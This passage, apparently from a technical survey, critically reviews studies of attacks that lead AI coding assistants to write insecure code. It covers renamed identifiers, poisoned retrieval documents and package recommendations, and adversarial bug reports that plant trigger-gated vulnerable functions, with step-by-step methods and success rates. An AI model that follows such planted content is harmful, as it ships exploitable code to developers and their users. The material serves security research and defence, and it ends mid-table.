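The rates in the table average slightly higher, at 84.2% for bugs and 52.5% for vulnerabilities. The 52.26% vulnerability rate is the one that matters for corrupted code, because most of the bugs would be no use to an attacker. Some of the bugs were subtle, though. On 48.72% of the HumanEval+ problems, at least one of the eight models wrote a faulty program that still passed more than 90% of the tests.

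The vulnerability rates are based on very few tasks. Without an attack, the models scored from 36% to 52%, all multiples of 4%, which fits a set of 25 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 solved 40% of the tasks, which would be 10, and the attack succeeded on 40% of those, or 4. GPT-4.1 solved 48%, which would be 12, and the attack succeeded on 50% of those, or 6.

These percentages also can't be compared with INSEC's. Jenko and colleagues tested their comments on held-out programs, while XOXO searches for a renaming on the same task used to score it, and may try thousands before one works. The 52.26% is therefore the chance that such a search finds a harmful renaming for a known task in a known context. A renaming chosen in advance is probably much less likely to affect a developer's next request.

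Much of the attack's strength seems to come from trying many names, since unguided search did nearly as well as the full algorithm, GCGS. On the bug tasks, GCGS raised the success rate by at most 8.79 points and usually needed fewer queries. On the vulnerability tasks, it raised the success rate by between 2 and 7 points against five of the six open-weight models and lowered it slightly against the sixth, but results for the same model typically varied by 3 to 9 points between runs. With unguided search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 produced bugs on more than 90% of tasks.

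The researchers also ran GCGS on Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the most resistant model, at temperature 1.0, and its vulnerability rate rose from 27.7% to 82.5%. They conclude that their temperature-0 results are a lower bound for real products, but I would discount the increase heavily.

At that temperature a model's output varies even when the code is unchanged, so a search that queries the model thousands of times would find some insecure outputs by chance.

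### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs permission to change the shared code, or a maintainer who will accept the change. Such an attacker could write the vulnerability directly. Renaming a variable is much less certain to work, but it is safer for the attacker because the change passes every test and, as with INSEC, another developer gets the blame.

The attacker must also meet a harder requirement, which is to predict the victim's request. The search only works if the attacker can reproduce the victim's context on their own machine, including the task and the code that the assistant will gather. A contributor might manage this if a project's public plans describe the next feature. Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that a renaming may not work in other contexts, though they think the Copilot demonstration suggests that some do.

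They also argue that their tests were conservative, since real assistants gather more context, and more relevant context, than three unrelated functions. The extra context could equally work against the attacker, because one odd name may matter less among thousands of lines than among three short functions. Their prompt also told the model to follow the naming and style of the functions provided, which drew its attention to what they had altered.

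The renamings may be easier to notice than the figures suggest. The successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and GPT-4.1 in CWEval each changed one identifier, and the altered code scored above 99 out of 100 on a standard measure of similarity. The score is high because so little of the text changed, and it doesn't measure whether the new name makes sense. The search took its names from a large collection of unrelated Python code. In the redirect example, a parameter called `results` became `adapter_mode`, which a careful reviewer would probably question, whereas `RAW_QUERIES` would not stand out.

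### Tests on newer models

All eight models date from April 2025 or earlier. The closest test on newer models is *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also changed only identifiers but chose the new names for their meaning. For example, it used names suggesting that a command comes from a trusted source to encourage command injection, and names suggesting that an earlier step had already checked the output to encourage cross-site scripting. INSEC's comments about sanitised input rely on a similar false assurance.

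The attacker starts with an unfinished Python file and has a coding agent rename its identifiers to fit the chosen theme. A fresh session then fills in the missing code, and two static analysers check the result for the intended weakness. If they don't find it, the agent renames more identifiers, for up to ten rounds. The attacker publishes the renamed file, still unfinished, and waits for someone else's agent to complete it.

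With the open-weight model Qwen-3.5-27B, success rates ranged from 22.5% to 56.0% across six coding agents. Chang and colleagues also tested ten models in three of those agents. Four of them give an idea of the spread:

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 75.0% | 30.0% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 11.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% |
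| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

The rates come from few files. In OpenCode, the ten models together yielded only 67 usable ones.

The study reports a rate of 0% for the original files, but only because the researchers discarded any file that produced the weakness in any of ten trial completions. A file with a true rate of 5% would pass this screening about 60% of the time. Other renamings of the same files provide a better comparison. Averaged over the six agents, neutral names led to the weakness in 6.6% of completions, random names in 11.8%, and the chosen names in 31.1%. The meaning of the names therefore appears to account for roughly 20 to 25 percentage points. This may be an overestimate, because the chosen names were selected through up to ten rounds of trials, and the study describes no such process for the random ones. The study also didn't test whether the completed programs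 worked.

Chang and colleagues report just 2.1% for XOXO on the same kinds of weakness, but they allowed it only 200 queries. In its own vulnerability tests, XOXO had needed about 3,000 to 6,000 on average. The result shows that XOXO needs many queries, but it is little evidence of how newer models would respond to a full search.

NameTrap requires less guesswork than XOXO because the gap in the published file largely determines the victim's task, and some files worked on models other than the one used to make them. For command injection, files made with one model worked on another in 52% to 73% of model pairs, depending on the agent. This is a lenient measure, since one vulnerable completion was enough for a pair to count.

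The NameTrap study did not test any vendor's most capable model. For those models, the nearest evidence is about finding vulnerabilities, not writing code. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) rewrote C and C++ projects without changing what they did or removing a known flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, demonstrated the flaw in 63.3% of attempts on the original code, 49.7% after mechanical rewrites, a category that includes renaming, and 36.8% after restructurings modelled on real developers' changes. Success rates also fell on average for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Current models are evidently still sensitive to how code is written, which is the weakness XOXO exploits, but whether renaming a variable can make them write insecure code remains untested.

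### Why instruction filters miss it

XOXO is an adversarial example, a term from image recognition research, where an attacker changes a few pixels of a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model gives the wrong label. In XOXO, the attacker changes a name in the code, which doesn't affect how the program runs but leads the model to write the wrong code. This isn't prompt injection in the strict sense, because the altered file contains no instructions, but it reaches the model by the same route, through material that someone other than the user can edit.

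NameTrap is closer to prompt injection, although its names don't contain instructions either. A name suggesting that a command is trusted gives the model false information about the program, whereas `adapter_mode` gives it no relevant information.

A filter against prompt injection removes or blocks text in the data that tries to direct the model, but XOXO uses no such text. Training a model to rank the user's instructions above those in retrieved files doesn't help either, since the model is already doing what the user asked. A filter could block particular names, but almost any name might be harmful in some context and harmless in every other. Replacing all names with neutral ones before the model reads the code would stop an attacker from exploiting them, but models rely on names to understand code, and Štorek and colleagues expect output quality to suffer.

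The only defence tested was adversarial fine-tuning, which further trains a model on successful attacks. New attacks still succeeded 87% to nearly 100% of the time. However, the test covered only three small models that classify C functions as vulnerable or safe, so the result is weak evidence about large models that write code.

Chang and colleagues added a sentence to the developer's request asking the agent to avoid CWE vulnerabilities. Across 30 combinations of model and agent, the attack's average success rate fell only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and it rose in 15 of the combinations. They also ran seven security analysers, three of them AI-based, on the renamed files before any agent had completed them. None reported the intended weakness, because the vulnerable code didn't exist yet. Scanning what the agent writes is more promising, although analysers often miss logical mistakes like the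 missing dot in GPT-4.1's redirect check.

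## Poisoned documentation and code examples that a model retrieves

A renamed variable reaches the model from the developer's own project, but assistants also bring in documentation, forum answers and other people's code. They often do this through retrieval-augmented code generation, in which a program searches a store of documents or code for items that resemble the developer's request and adds the closest ones to the context. Retrieval helps most with problems the model can't solve from memory. In *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants*, Zeng, Go and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 solved only 19 of 50 recently answered questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

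### How a planted document reaches the generated code

The retriever is the component that searches the store. A keyword retriever such as BM25 scores each item by the words it shares with the request. An embedding retriever converts each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks the items by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the request's, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The k highest-ranked items go into the prompt, sometimes after a second model has reordered them.

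If q is the request, K the original store and P whatever the attacker has added to it, the model M writes

y = M(q, R(q, K ∪ P))

where R returns the k best items. The attacker controls only P, and has to win twice:

chance of success = chance of being retrieved × chance of being copied once retrieved

A planted item that the retriever selects for 40% of requests, and that the model copies half the time, corrupts 20% of the results.

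### A correct answer with a harmful comment: HACKODE

In HACKODE, an attack by Zeng and colleagues, the planted code is correct. One of their examples starts with an unanswered Stack Overflow question about DirectX, Microsoft's graphics library. A programmer wants a histogram, which counts how many of an image's pixels fall into each range of brightness, but gets no output.

1. The attacker writes a working answer. It reserves a block of memory with room for one number per bin, then asks DirectX to fill the block.
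2. They choose a small change that would make the code unsafe, and search for a string of characters that leads a model to make that change.
3. They put the string in a comment near the line in question and post the answer.
4. A developer asks an assistant the same question. The assistant finds the answer and adds it to the prompt.
5. The model writes its own version of the code, with the change.

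Simplified, the line in the posted answer and the line the model writes are:

```cpp
GetValue(..., data, binCount * sizeof(float));        // posted answer
GetValue(..., data, (binCount + 1) * sizeof(float));  // generated code
```

With 256 bins, the block holds 1,024 bytes, but the second line gives its size as 1,028. Zeng and colleagues classify this as an out-of-bounds write, a flaw that lets a program overwrite whatever is stored next in memory. They warn that attackers could use it to take over a device, although a four-byte overwrite falls far short of that. The posted answer doesn't have this flaw, so anyone who tests it will find that it works.

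Unlike INSEC, which needed only a model's outputs, this search needs the model's parameters to compute gradients, which estimate how replacing each token would affect the probability of the unsafe line. The string begins as random symbols plus the fragment that differs between the safe and unsafe versions, so it may contain a hint as well as gibberish. The search first finds a string that works with one fixed prompt, then refines it on random combinations of wording, instructions and prompt layout, since the attacker can't know which ones the victim's assistant uses. The finished strings averaged 33 tokens.

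Across 35 Stack Overflow questions, the attack succeeded on 77.1% with Llama2-7B, 80.0% with Mistral-7B, 94.3% with CodeLlama-7B and 85.7% with StarChat2-15B, an average of 84.3%. The researchers tested new prompts separately, so these rates appear to be for prompts that the search had already used. On the new prompts, the strings that had worked before succeeded 58.0% of the time, or about 49% if questions for which the search had found no string count as failures.

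They also tried the attack on ChatChat, an open-source assistant that can search Stack Overflow, and report an average success rate of 75.9% across two models. The individual rates match 23 successes out of 28 with Mistral-7B and 23 out of 33 with CodeLlama-7B, again leaving out the questions where the search had failed. If all 35 questions were counted, each model's rate would be 66%.

These figures don't include the chance that a poisoned page is retrieved. To avoid spreading harmful answers, the researchers put their pages on a local server and had ChatChat search there. The study doesn't report what share of the searched collection was poisoned, and HACKODE does nothing to raise a page's rank. Zeng and colleagues expect correct answers to rank well on their own, which is plausible for a question nobody else has answered but much less so for a popular one.

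### Raising a document's rank: ImportSnare

*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) studies popular topics, where a planted document competes with many others. The attacker wants the generated code to import a malicious package, such as `matplotlib_safe`, instead of a well-known one, such as the plotting library matplotlib. Wang and colleagues study attacks that pursue the same goal through instruction files.

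The attacker doesn't know what developers will ask, so they collect similar programming questions as stand-ins. They then prepare each document in four steps:

1. They run the stand-in questions through a retriever on their own machine and pick documents that it returns.
2. They add a ranking string of up to 20 tokens at the end of a line. A search guided by gradients chooses both the tokens and the line.
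3. They add a comment after the import line that recommends the malicious package as safer or more stable. Several language models write candidate comments, which the attacker translates into eight languages. A small local model, Llama-3.2-3B, shows which version makes the malicious name most probable.
4. They adjust the ranking string again, because the new comment has changed the document's embedding.

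The ranking string Δ is the one that maximises

(1/n) × Σ cos(E(D + Δ), E(qᵢ))

where D is the document, E gives a text's embedding, and q₁ to qₙ are the stand-in questions that had brought up this document. In other words, the string moves the document closer to the questions people are likely to ask. It needn't make sense to a reader.

The researchers set aside 20% of their questions for testing and counted a success when the generated code imported the malicious package. A selection of their results shows how widely the rates varied:

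| Real package → planted name | Planted share of store | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib → matplotlib_safe | 0.15% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 27.4% | 25.8% |
| pandas → pandas_v2 | 0.21% | 36.0% | 38.4% | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| seaborn → malware_seaborn | 0.03% | 53.3% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| requests → requstss | 0.02% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
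| scraper (Rust) → rsscraper | 0.27% | 63.3% | 67.3% | 65.3% | 95.9% |
| uuid (JavaScript) → uuid_safe | 2.81% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 5.1% |

Misspelled names did badly, apparently because models correct the spelling. A name containing the word "malware" did surprisingly well, but 53.3% probably means 8 questions out of 15, since the seaborn rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth. The study didn't test whether the programs ran.

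The ranking string made the attack more effective. When the planted documents used a plain recommendation without the string, they made up an average of 3.0 of the ten documents retrieved for a matplotlib question, and GPT-4o-mini imported the malicious package 19.4% of the time. With the full method, they made up 7.4 of the ten, and the model imported the package 67.7% of the time.

However, the string's effectiveness depends heavily on the retriever. Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the victim's retriever, but they built and tested the documents with the same one for their main results. When they tested with three others, GPT-4o-mini's rate for `pandas_v2` fell from 36.0% to 30.2%, 15.1% and 1.2%. For a misspelling of scikit-learn, a machine-learning package, it fell from 45.2% to 12.9% with one retriever and to zero with the other two.

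The planted documents also make up a much larger share of the relevant documents than of the whole store. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V3, the attack began to work once they made up about 3% of the documents that mention matplotlib, or 0.01% of the whole store. By the same ratio, the 0.15% in the main test would be very roughly half of everything the store held on matplotlib. Most of a large store is irrelevant to any one request, so a planted document competes only with the few others on its subject.

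### Vulnerable examples with no instructions

An attacker can also plant vulnerable code without a comment or recommendation. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. They built the knowledge base from 12,053 repaired functions in ReposVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities and their fixes, and poisoned it with vulnerable versions of the functions.

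In one scenario, the attacker can predict the developer's request. They use their own embedding model to find the vulnerable function that best matches it, then plant that function in the retrieval store. One function is only 0.008% of the store, but an attacker who wants to corrupt a thousand different requests may need to plant a thousand functions.

In the other scenario, the attacker knows nothing about the requests. They sort the store into groups of similar functions, pick the most typical functions in each group, and plant the nearest vulnerable match for each of those functions. The table gives the share of generated functions judged vulnerable when the embedding retriever JINA supplied one example per request.

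| Model | Clean store | One function planted for a known request | Blind planting, equal to 20% of the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 34% | 28% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 48% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25% | 44% | 32% |

The paper's main result is that a single planted function can raise the share of CodeLlama's generated code that is vulnerable from 29% to 48%, an increase of 19 points. JINA selected a vulnerable function for 38% of requests. If the whole increase came from those requests, the code generated for about half of them changed from safe to vulnerable. Blind planting took about 2,400 functions to raise the rate by 6 to 10 points.

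The attack worked better with a more accurate retriever. JINA ranked the right function first for 79% of requests, compared with 14% for BM25. With BM25, one planted function raised the vulnerability rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

The absolute rates are uncertain because a language model judged the code. That model's published precision and recall on matched pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% to 19% of the repaired ones, depending on the programming language. False alarms may account for much of the 29% rate on the clean store. Some of the increases are also hard to explain. For example, with nine planted functions, BM25 selected vulnerable code for 7% of requests, yet Llama-3's vulnerability rate rose by 11 points.

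The set-up also encouraged copying, because the store contained the correct answer to every request. GPT-4o's code scored 0.75 for similarity to that answer with JINA, which usually found it, and 0.18 with BM25, which usually didn't. The models mostly reproduced the function they were given, and a real store will rarely contain such a close match.

A newer attack creates the close match on purpose. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, started from safe functions and removed the protection from each. In one, they replaced a check on the name of a requested log file with a call that only trims spaces, so a visitor could ask for files outside the log folder. They also wrote in a comment that the code was safe, much like INSEC's false assurances about sanitised input.

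They planted 85 such functions, 0.7% of a store built from the same collection, and the retriever placed every one among the top three results for its request. The generated code contained the intended weakness in 93% of cases with Code Llama 13B and in 80% each with Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. Each test request described what the planted function does, which made retrieval easy. On 50 security-related requests that the attacker hadn't anticipated, the retriever selected a planted function 8 times, and 6 of the results were vulnerable.

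This evaluation also used a language model as the judge. GLM-5.1 found the weakness in 80% of Qwen's outputs, while a smaller judge model found it in all of them.

### Instructions compared with examples

Gadey and colleagues also tested how much the false comments contributed. With Code Llama, 79 of the 85 outputs were vulnerable when the planted functions had the comments, 77 when they didn't, and 25 when the researchers added safe functions instead. The flawed code, rather than the comments, caused nearly all of the increase.

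HACKODE is the opposite case, because its example is safe and the comment causes the damage. ImportSnare's comment is closer to an ordinary instruction, because it openly recommends a package. Comments like these can make a model do something it would otherwise almost never do, such as import a newly created package. ImportSnare's recommendation can also apply to any request that involves the package, such as one for a bar chart or a map, while a flawed example is useful to an attacker only when the request resembles it.

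A flawed example, like XOXO's renamed variables, contains no instructions for a filter to find, and a developer who reads it sees ordinary code with a common mistake. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites work by Qu and colleagues in which explicit malicious instructions never succeeded against coding agents with strong defences, but the same payload succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time when hidden in documentation that the agent reused. That work concerned harmful actions by agents rather than weaknesses in the code they write, so it only indirectly supports the comparison between flawed examples and explicit instructions.

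Adding relevant security advice to the prompt partly protects a model against flawed examples. When Gadey and colleagues did this with a system called CodeGuarder, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 71% on Code Llama and from 80% to 40% on Qwen. The planted functions still reached the prompt in nearly every Code Llama test.

### From laboratory stores to the live web

An agent that searches the web, rather than a fixed store of 12,053 functions, can rephrase its query, open several results and compare them. The search engine may weigh links and a site's reputation as well as a page's wording, so a ranking string tuned to one embedding model may have no effect. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the extra ranking steps in real systems could weaken their attack.

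The web also has advantages for attackers. They can publish a page without waiting for someone to copy it into a document store, target a question that has no good answer, and use ordinary search-engine optimisation. Ye and colleagues got GitHub Copilot to suggest a malicious package by altering a reference document, but they report no success rate for real assistants.

Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of model and agent program, using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot's command-line tool. Each agent had to set up a newly copied project whose README or other set-up files directed it to the wrong package, an untrusted source or a version with known flaws. An attacker could add such a change to an established project if its reviewers missed the altered README.

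The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings, which fits ImportSnare's poor results with such misspellings. They were less reliable with plausible variants, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`, and nearly all the agents installed packages from untrusted sources. The agent program mattered as much as the model. When the researchers changed only the program, the first program caught an untrusted source on the local machine in 10 of 10 runs, and the second in 9 of 30. When the untrusted source was on the internet, the first caught it in 0 of 10 runs, and the second in 10 of 10.

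In these tests, the README doesn't have to outrank other documents to be retrieved, because the agent reads it as part of its task. The tests measure what the agent installs rather than whether the code it writes is safe, though a malicious package can cause harm during installation. The retrieval studies do measure generated code, but they used models that vendors have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or open models with at most 16 billion parameters.

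## Bug reports that lead a repair agent to write a vulnerable patch

A bug report, like a project's README, reaches the agent as part of its task. Almost anyone can file one on a public project, and an agent can then read it, edit the code and propose a fix. Researchers call this process automated program repair and the proposed change a patch.

Besides describing the problem, a bug report usually includes code that reproduces it, and often a traceback, the list of function calls that Python prints when a program crashes. Repair agents rely on these details to find the faulty function, and an attacker can write them as easily as an honest user can. The reporter may also control material outside the report. According to Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a blog post about a benchmark from Concordia University, agents sent to fix an issue also read its comments, linked PDFs and websites.

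### How a report becomes a patch

After the agent finishes, an automated system runs the project's tests. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that merge any patch that passes, with little or no human review. SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for repair agents, applies a similar criterion to real bugs from GitHub projects. A patch succeeds if it makes the tests for that bug pass and doesn't break the others.

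In the simplest attack, the attacker files a bug report asking for the vulnerable change. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk in Language Model-Based Automated Program Repair*, demonstrated this on Django, a website framework. Django's maintainers had fixed a flaw in a function that strips HTML tags from text by adding a check for suspicious input. In their bug report, the researchers named the fix, claimed that the check was rejecting legitimate pages, and asked for its removal. The report passed a safety filter, and a second model classified it as suitable for automatic repair. The repair agent, SWE-agent, deleted the check. Neither GitHub Copilot's code review nor the static analyser CodeQL flagged the change.

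Przymus and colleagues tested 51 such reports, and 90% led to the patch the attacker wanted. That figure includes reports with goals other than a vulnerable patch. In one, the researchers requested a file containing the digits of π written out in English, to show that a reporter could control the agent's output. The reports were cheap to make, since the researchers wrote the more elaborate ones with DevStral 24B, an open-weight model that runs on a consumer graphics card.

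If an attacker asks the agent to undo a security fix, the harmful change is the whole patch, so a maintainer who knows the code's history can reject it at a glance. In later attacks, the attacker starts from a real bug and gets the agent to add a vulnerability while fixing it.

### Advice added to a real report: FCV patches

In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) define a functionally correct yet vulnerable (FCV) patch as one that fixes the reported bug and passes every test but contains a weakness from the CWE catalogue. Their method, FCV-Attack, adds a few lines of developer-style advice to the end of an existing bug report. To make a program leak private information, for example, the attacker recommends logging variable values to help with troubleshooting. The attacker submits the report once and needs no feedback from the agent.

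Peng and colleagues tried four weaknesses on 12 combinations of agent and model. The leak through logging, CWE-538, worked far better than the others, succeeding 40.7% of the time with GPT-5 mini in the OpenHands agent. Averaged over all four weaknesses and three agents, the success rate was only 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13.7% for GPT-5 mini, the two most susceptible models. They suggest that the logging attack worked better because a request for more logging seems harmless, whereas models have learned to avoid plainly dangerous operations such as running text as code.

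Agents also add careless logging when there is no attack, so the attack's effect has to be measured against that baseline. For Qwen3-Coder, the attack raised the rate of CWE-538 from 9.5% to 19.0%. For Kimi-K2-Instruct, it raised the rate from 0.8% to 54.2%, so the attack accounts for nearly all of that model's cases.

In another test on Kimi-K2-Instruct, the researchers left the advice in the report but replaced the agent's intermediate steps with a recording of a clean run. The attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time. They attribute this to contamination of the model's key-value cache, where it stores its processing of earlier text. I don't think the result needs a special explanation, because the advice was still in the context when the model wrote the patch, and the cache is how the model keeps that context available. Either way, someone who watches which files an agent opens and which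 commands it runs may see nothing wrong before the vulnerable patch appears.

### Why earlier attacks produced dead code

A weakness in a patch is useful to an attacker only if the program runs it. Suppose a report persuades an agent to add a vulnerable function named `normalise`. If no other line calls that function, it is dead code and can't do any harm. A single call makes the difference:

```python
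def read_title(text):
    normalise(text)      # without this line, normalise() never runs
    ...
```

Chen et al. adapted three earlier attacks to SWE-bench, including those by Przymus et al. and Peng et al., and counted a patch as vulnerable only if other code called the vulnerable function. By that standard, the earlier attacks succeeded on at most 20% of correct patches, and usually on far fewer. The agents often wrote the requested function without adding any code that called it.

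The comparison puts FCV-Attack at some disadvantage. The main test used operating-system command injection (CWE-78), in which a program runs a command supplied by an attacker, whereas FCV-Attack does best with a logging line that needs no new function. But checking whether the vulnerable code is called is sensible, and a study that omits this check may count many weaknesses that nobody could exploit.

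### SWExploit step by step

In SWExploit, an attack designed by Chen and colleagues, the attacker asks the agent for a function that does something dangerous if a piece of text begins with a trigger phrase and otherwise does nothing. The researchers call the dangerous path a ghost branch. The project's tests never enter it unless one of them happens to use the phrase.

The goal can be written as two conditions. Let G(x) be the output of the repaired program for input x. The attacker wants a report whose patch gives

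G(x) = y for every test (x, y), and G(x\*) = y\*

where x\* is an input containing the trigger and y\* is the harmful result. To find such a report, the attacker starts from a genuine one:

1. **Choose where the program could reach the weakness.** The attacker collects the files and functions named in the report's traceback, reruns the faulty code, and records what kind of data each function receives. They discard functions that don't take text, since the trigger is text. A language model ranks the rest, and the best candidate becomes the entry point.
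2. **Write the new report.** The language model invents a second traceback, in which the program crashes at the entry point because a function is missing. It adds a requirement of one or two sentences describing what the missing function should do, and code that supposedly reproduces the crash. It then blends these into the original report, most of which stays as it was.
3. **Refine it.** The attacker runs the repair agent on the report and checks whether the patch defines the vulnerable function and whether other code calls it. The language model revises the report in light of the answers, for up to ten rounds.

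The agent therefore sees one real bug and one invented bug, and writing the vulnerable function looks like the fix for the invented one. The same bug often produces slightly different tracebacks on different users' computers, so the extra material needn't look strange.

The first step matters most. With mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source agent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the full attack produced vulnerable code that other code called in 77% of patches. The rate fell to 1% without the first step, 31% without the second, and 53% without refinement. An attacker who can't run the agent beforehand, and so can't refine the report, therefore still has a fair chance of success. Reports made for one model also worked on others, sometimes better than on the original.

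### Flagged patches and exploited patches

Chen and colleagues ran SWExploit on bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-bug collection, using 12 combinations of agent and model. The table shows seven of these combinations. "Flagged" means the static analyser Bandit reported the weakness and other code called the vulnerable function. "Exploited" means the researchers triggered the weakness with a suitable input. Both columns are shares of the patches that fixed the original bug.

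| Agent | Model | Bugs fixed, no attack | Bugs fixed, attack | Correct patches flagged | Correct patches exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 17% | 75% | 33% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 41% | 80% | 10% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 48% | 78% | 53% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 30% | 74% | 46% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 11% | 91% | 73% |
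| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 46% | 45% | 87% | 45% |
| ExpeRepair | Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 48% | 75% | 42% |

The study's highest success rate, 91% of correct patches containing a flagged weakness, was with Gemini 2.0 Flash. But that model fixed only 11% of the bugs, so only about 10% of all reports led to a patch that was both correct and flagged. With Claude Sonnet 4 in the same agent, the rate among correct patches was lower, at 78%, but about 37% of all reports led to such a patch. An attacker who files one report and hopes the project merges the result therefore has a better chance if the agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.

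The exploited column uses a stricter test. The researchers wrote test inputs by hand and replaced the harmful command with one that only creates a folder. Across all 12 combinations, they exploited 10% to 73% of the correct patches, compared with 71% to 91% flagged. They describe the exploited figures as a minimum, because each agent connects the function differently and a fixed set of inputs can't reach every version. That could explain why they exploited so few of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches, but many of those patches may instead call the function without ever passing it the attacker's text. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

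The main test used a meaningless string of letters as the trigger. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exploited share of correct patches rose from 46% to between 58% and 69% when the trigger was instead a common word, a date or a familiar web address, which would look more natural in a patch. The results also depended on which model wrote the bug reports. In a separate test against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reports written by Claude Sonnet 4 led to flagged weaknesses in 94% of correct patches, compared with 39% for reports written by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

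Someone reading the patch would have a reasonable chance of noticing a function that runs a command when its input starts with a certain phrase. Chen and colleagues argue that many patches are too long for a reader to catch this, and give an average of 764 lines, but the main results depend on nobody reading the patches closely.

### SWEADV: reports made to work on any agent

SWExploit tunes each report on the agent it will attack. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted reports that anyone could use to test any agent. Their benchmark, SWEADV, has 750 reports covering 150 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, with one report per bug for each of five attacks. The attacks are running a command, loading untrusted data unsafely, writing to a file path the attacker chooses, tying up the computer with slow work, and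 hashing secrets with a weak algorithm.

To make a report, the researchers find the function that the human developers' fix changed most. They then invent a helper function, named in the project's style, that reads an environment variable (a setting that a program receives from the system it runs on) and uses its value in a dangerous way. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the bug report so that it also asks for this helper, presented as routine maintenance.

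The report then has to pass a trial. The researchers give it to mini-SWE-agent, again running Gemini 2.5 Pro, and check whether the patch defines the helper and calls it from the right place. If so, the report enters the benchmark. If not, they tell Gemini 2.5 Pro what went wrong and it tries again. The trial doesn't require the patch to pass the project's tests.

For the main experiment, Trad and colleagues gave the 750 reports to three other models in the same agent:

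| Model | Passed tests, original reports | Passed tests, SWEADV reports | Contained the weakness, with a call to it | Both passed and contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% |

The last column averages 51.7%, which is lower than SWExploit's results because it is a share of all reports rather than of correct patches. As a share of correct patches, the three rates are about 83%, 74% and 76%, well within SWExploit's range.

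The trial on Gemini 2.5 Pro raises these rates because the benchmark includes only reports that worked in it. The study doesn't report how many attempts failed. The 51.7% is therefore the chance that a report proven on one model will work on another, and a first draft would probably do worse. For instance, if the trial had rejected half of all drafts, and a fifth of the rejected ones would have worked on GPT-5-Mini, the success rate for first drafts on that model would have been about 36% rather than 52.5%. However, an attacker can run the same trial before filing a report, so the filtered rate is a fair estimate for one who does.

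Using the developers' fix is harder to defend as a model of a real attack. The fix determines where the helper goes, though neither the report-writing model nor the repair agent sees the fix. An attacker who reports an unfixed bug would have to guess the right function, or find it from a traceback as SWExploit does.

The weaknesses are also less serious than they sound because they depend on environment variables, and someone who can set those for a running program usually has considerable access to the machine already. SWExploit's trigger can arrive in ordinary text, so a successful patch of that kind is probably more useful to an outsider. Trad and colleagues ran the patched programs with suitable settings and confirmed that the weaknesses could be activated.

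The researchers also reran SWExploit on the three models, and it succeeded on only 18.8% to 26.4% of reports. This trial again favours SWEADV, because none of the SWExploit reports had been tuned for these models. The published SWExploit materials included reports for only one of the five attacks, so the researchers had to reconstruct the reports for the other four. The rerun is better evidence that SWExploit needs tuning than that SWEADV's reports are more dangerous.

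Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the study, was tested only on the 206 reports that had already succeeded on all three other models. For 85.4% of these, it produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the weakness. Trad and colleagues suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more faithfully, but a test on preselected reports can't establish that. It does show that Claude Opus 4.5 would fail on at least 23% of the full set of 750 reports, since it failed on about 176. Anthropic has since released newer models, which the study doesn't cover.

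### Why passing the tests is weak evidence of security

As the earlier customer lookup example showed, passing tests doesn't show how code handles inputs that nobody thought to try. This gap is tolerable for ordinary bugs, because tests tend to cover what users do most. But an attacker deliberately chooses something users don't do, and on a public project can also read the tests and pick a trigger that none of them contains.

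SWEADV's results make it possible to measure how little the tests reveal. The table below, calculated from the rates above, compares patches that contained the intended weakness with those that didn't:

| Model | Vulnerable patches that passed the tests | Other patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
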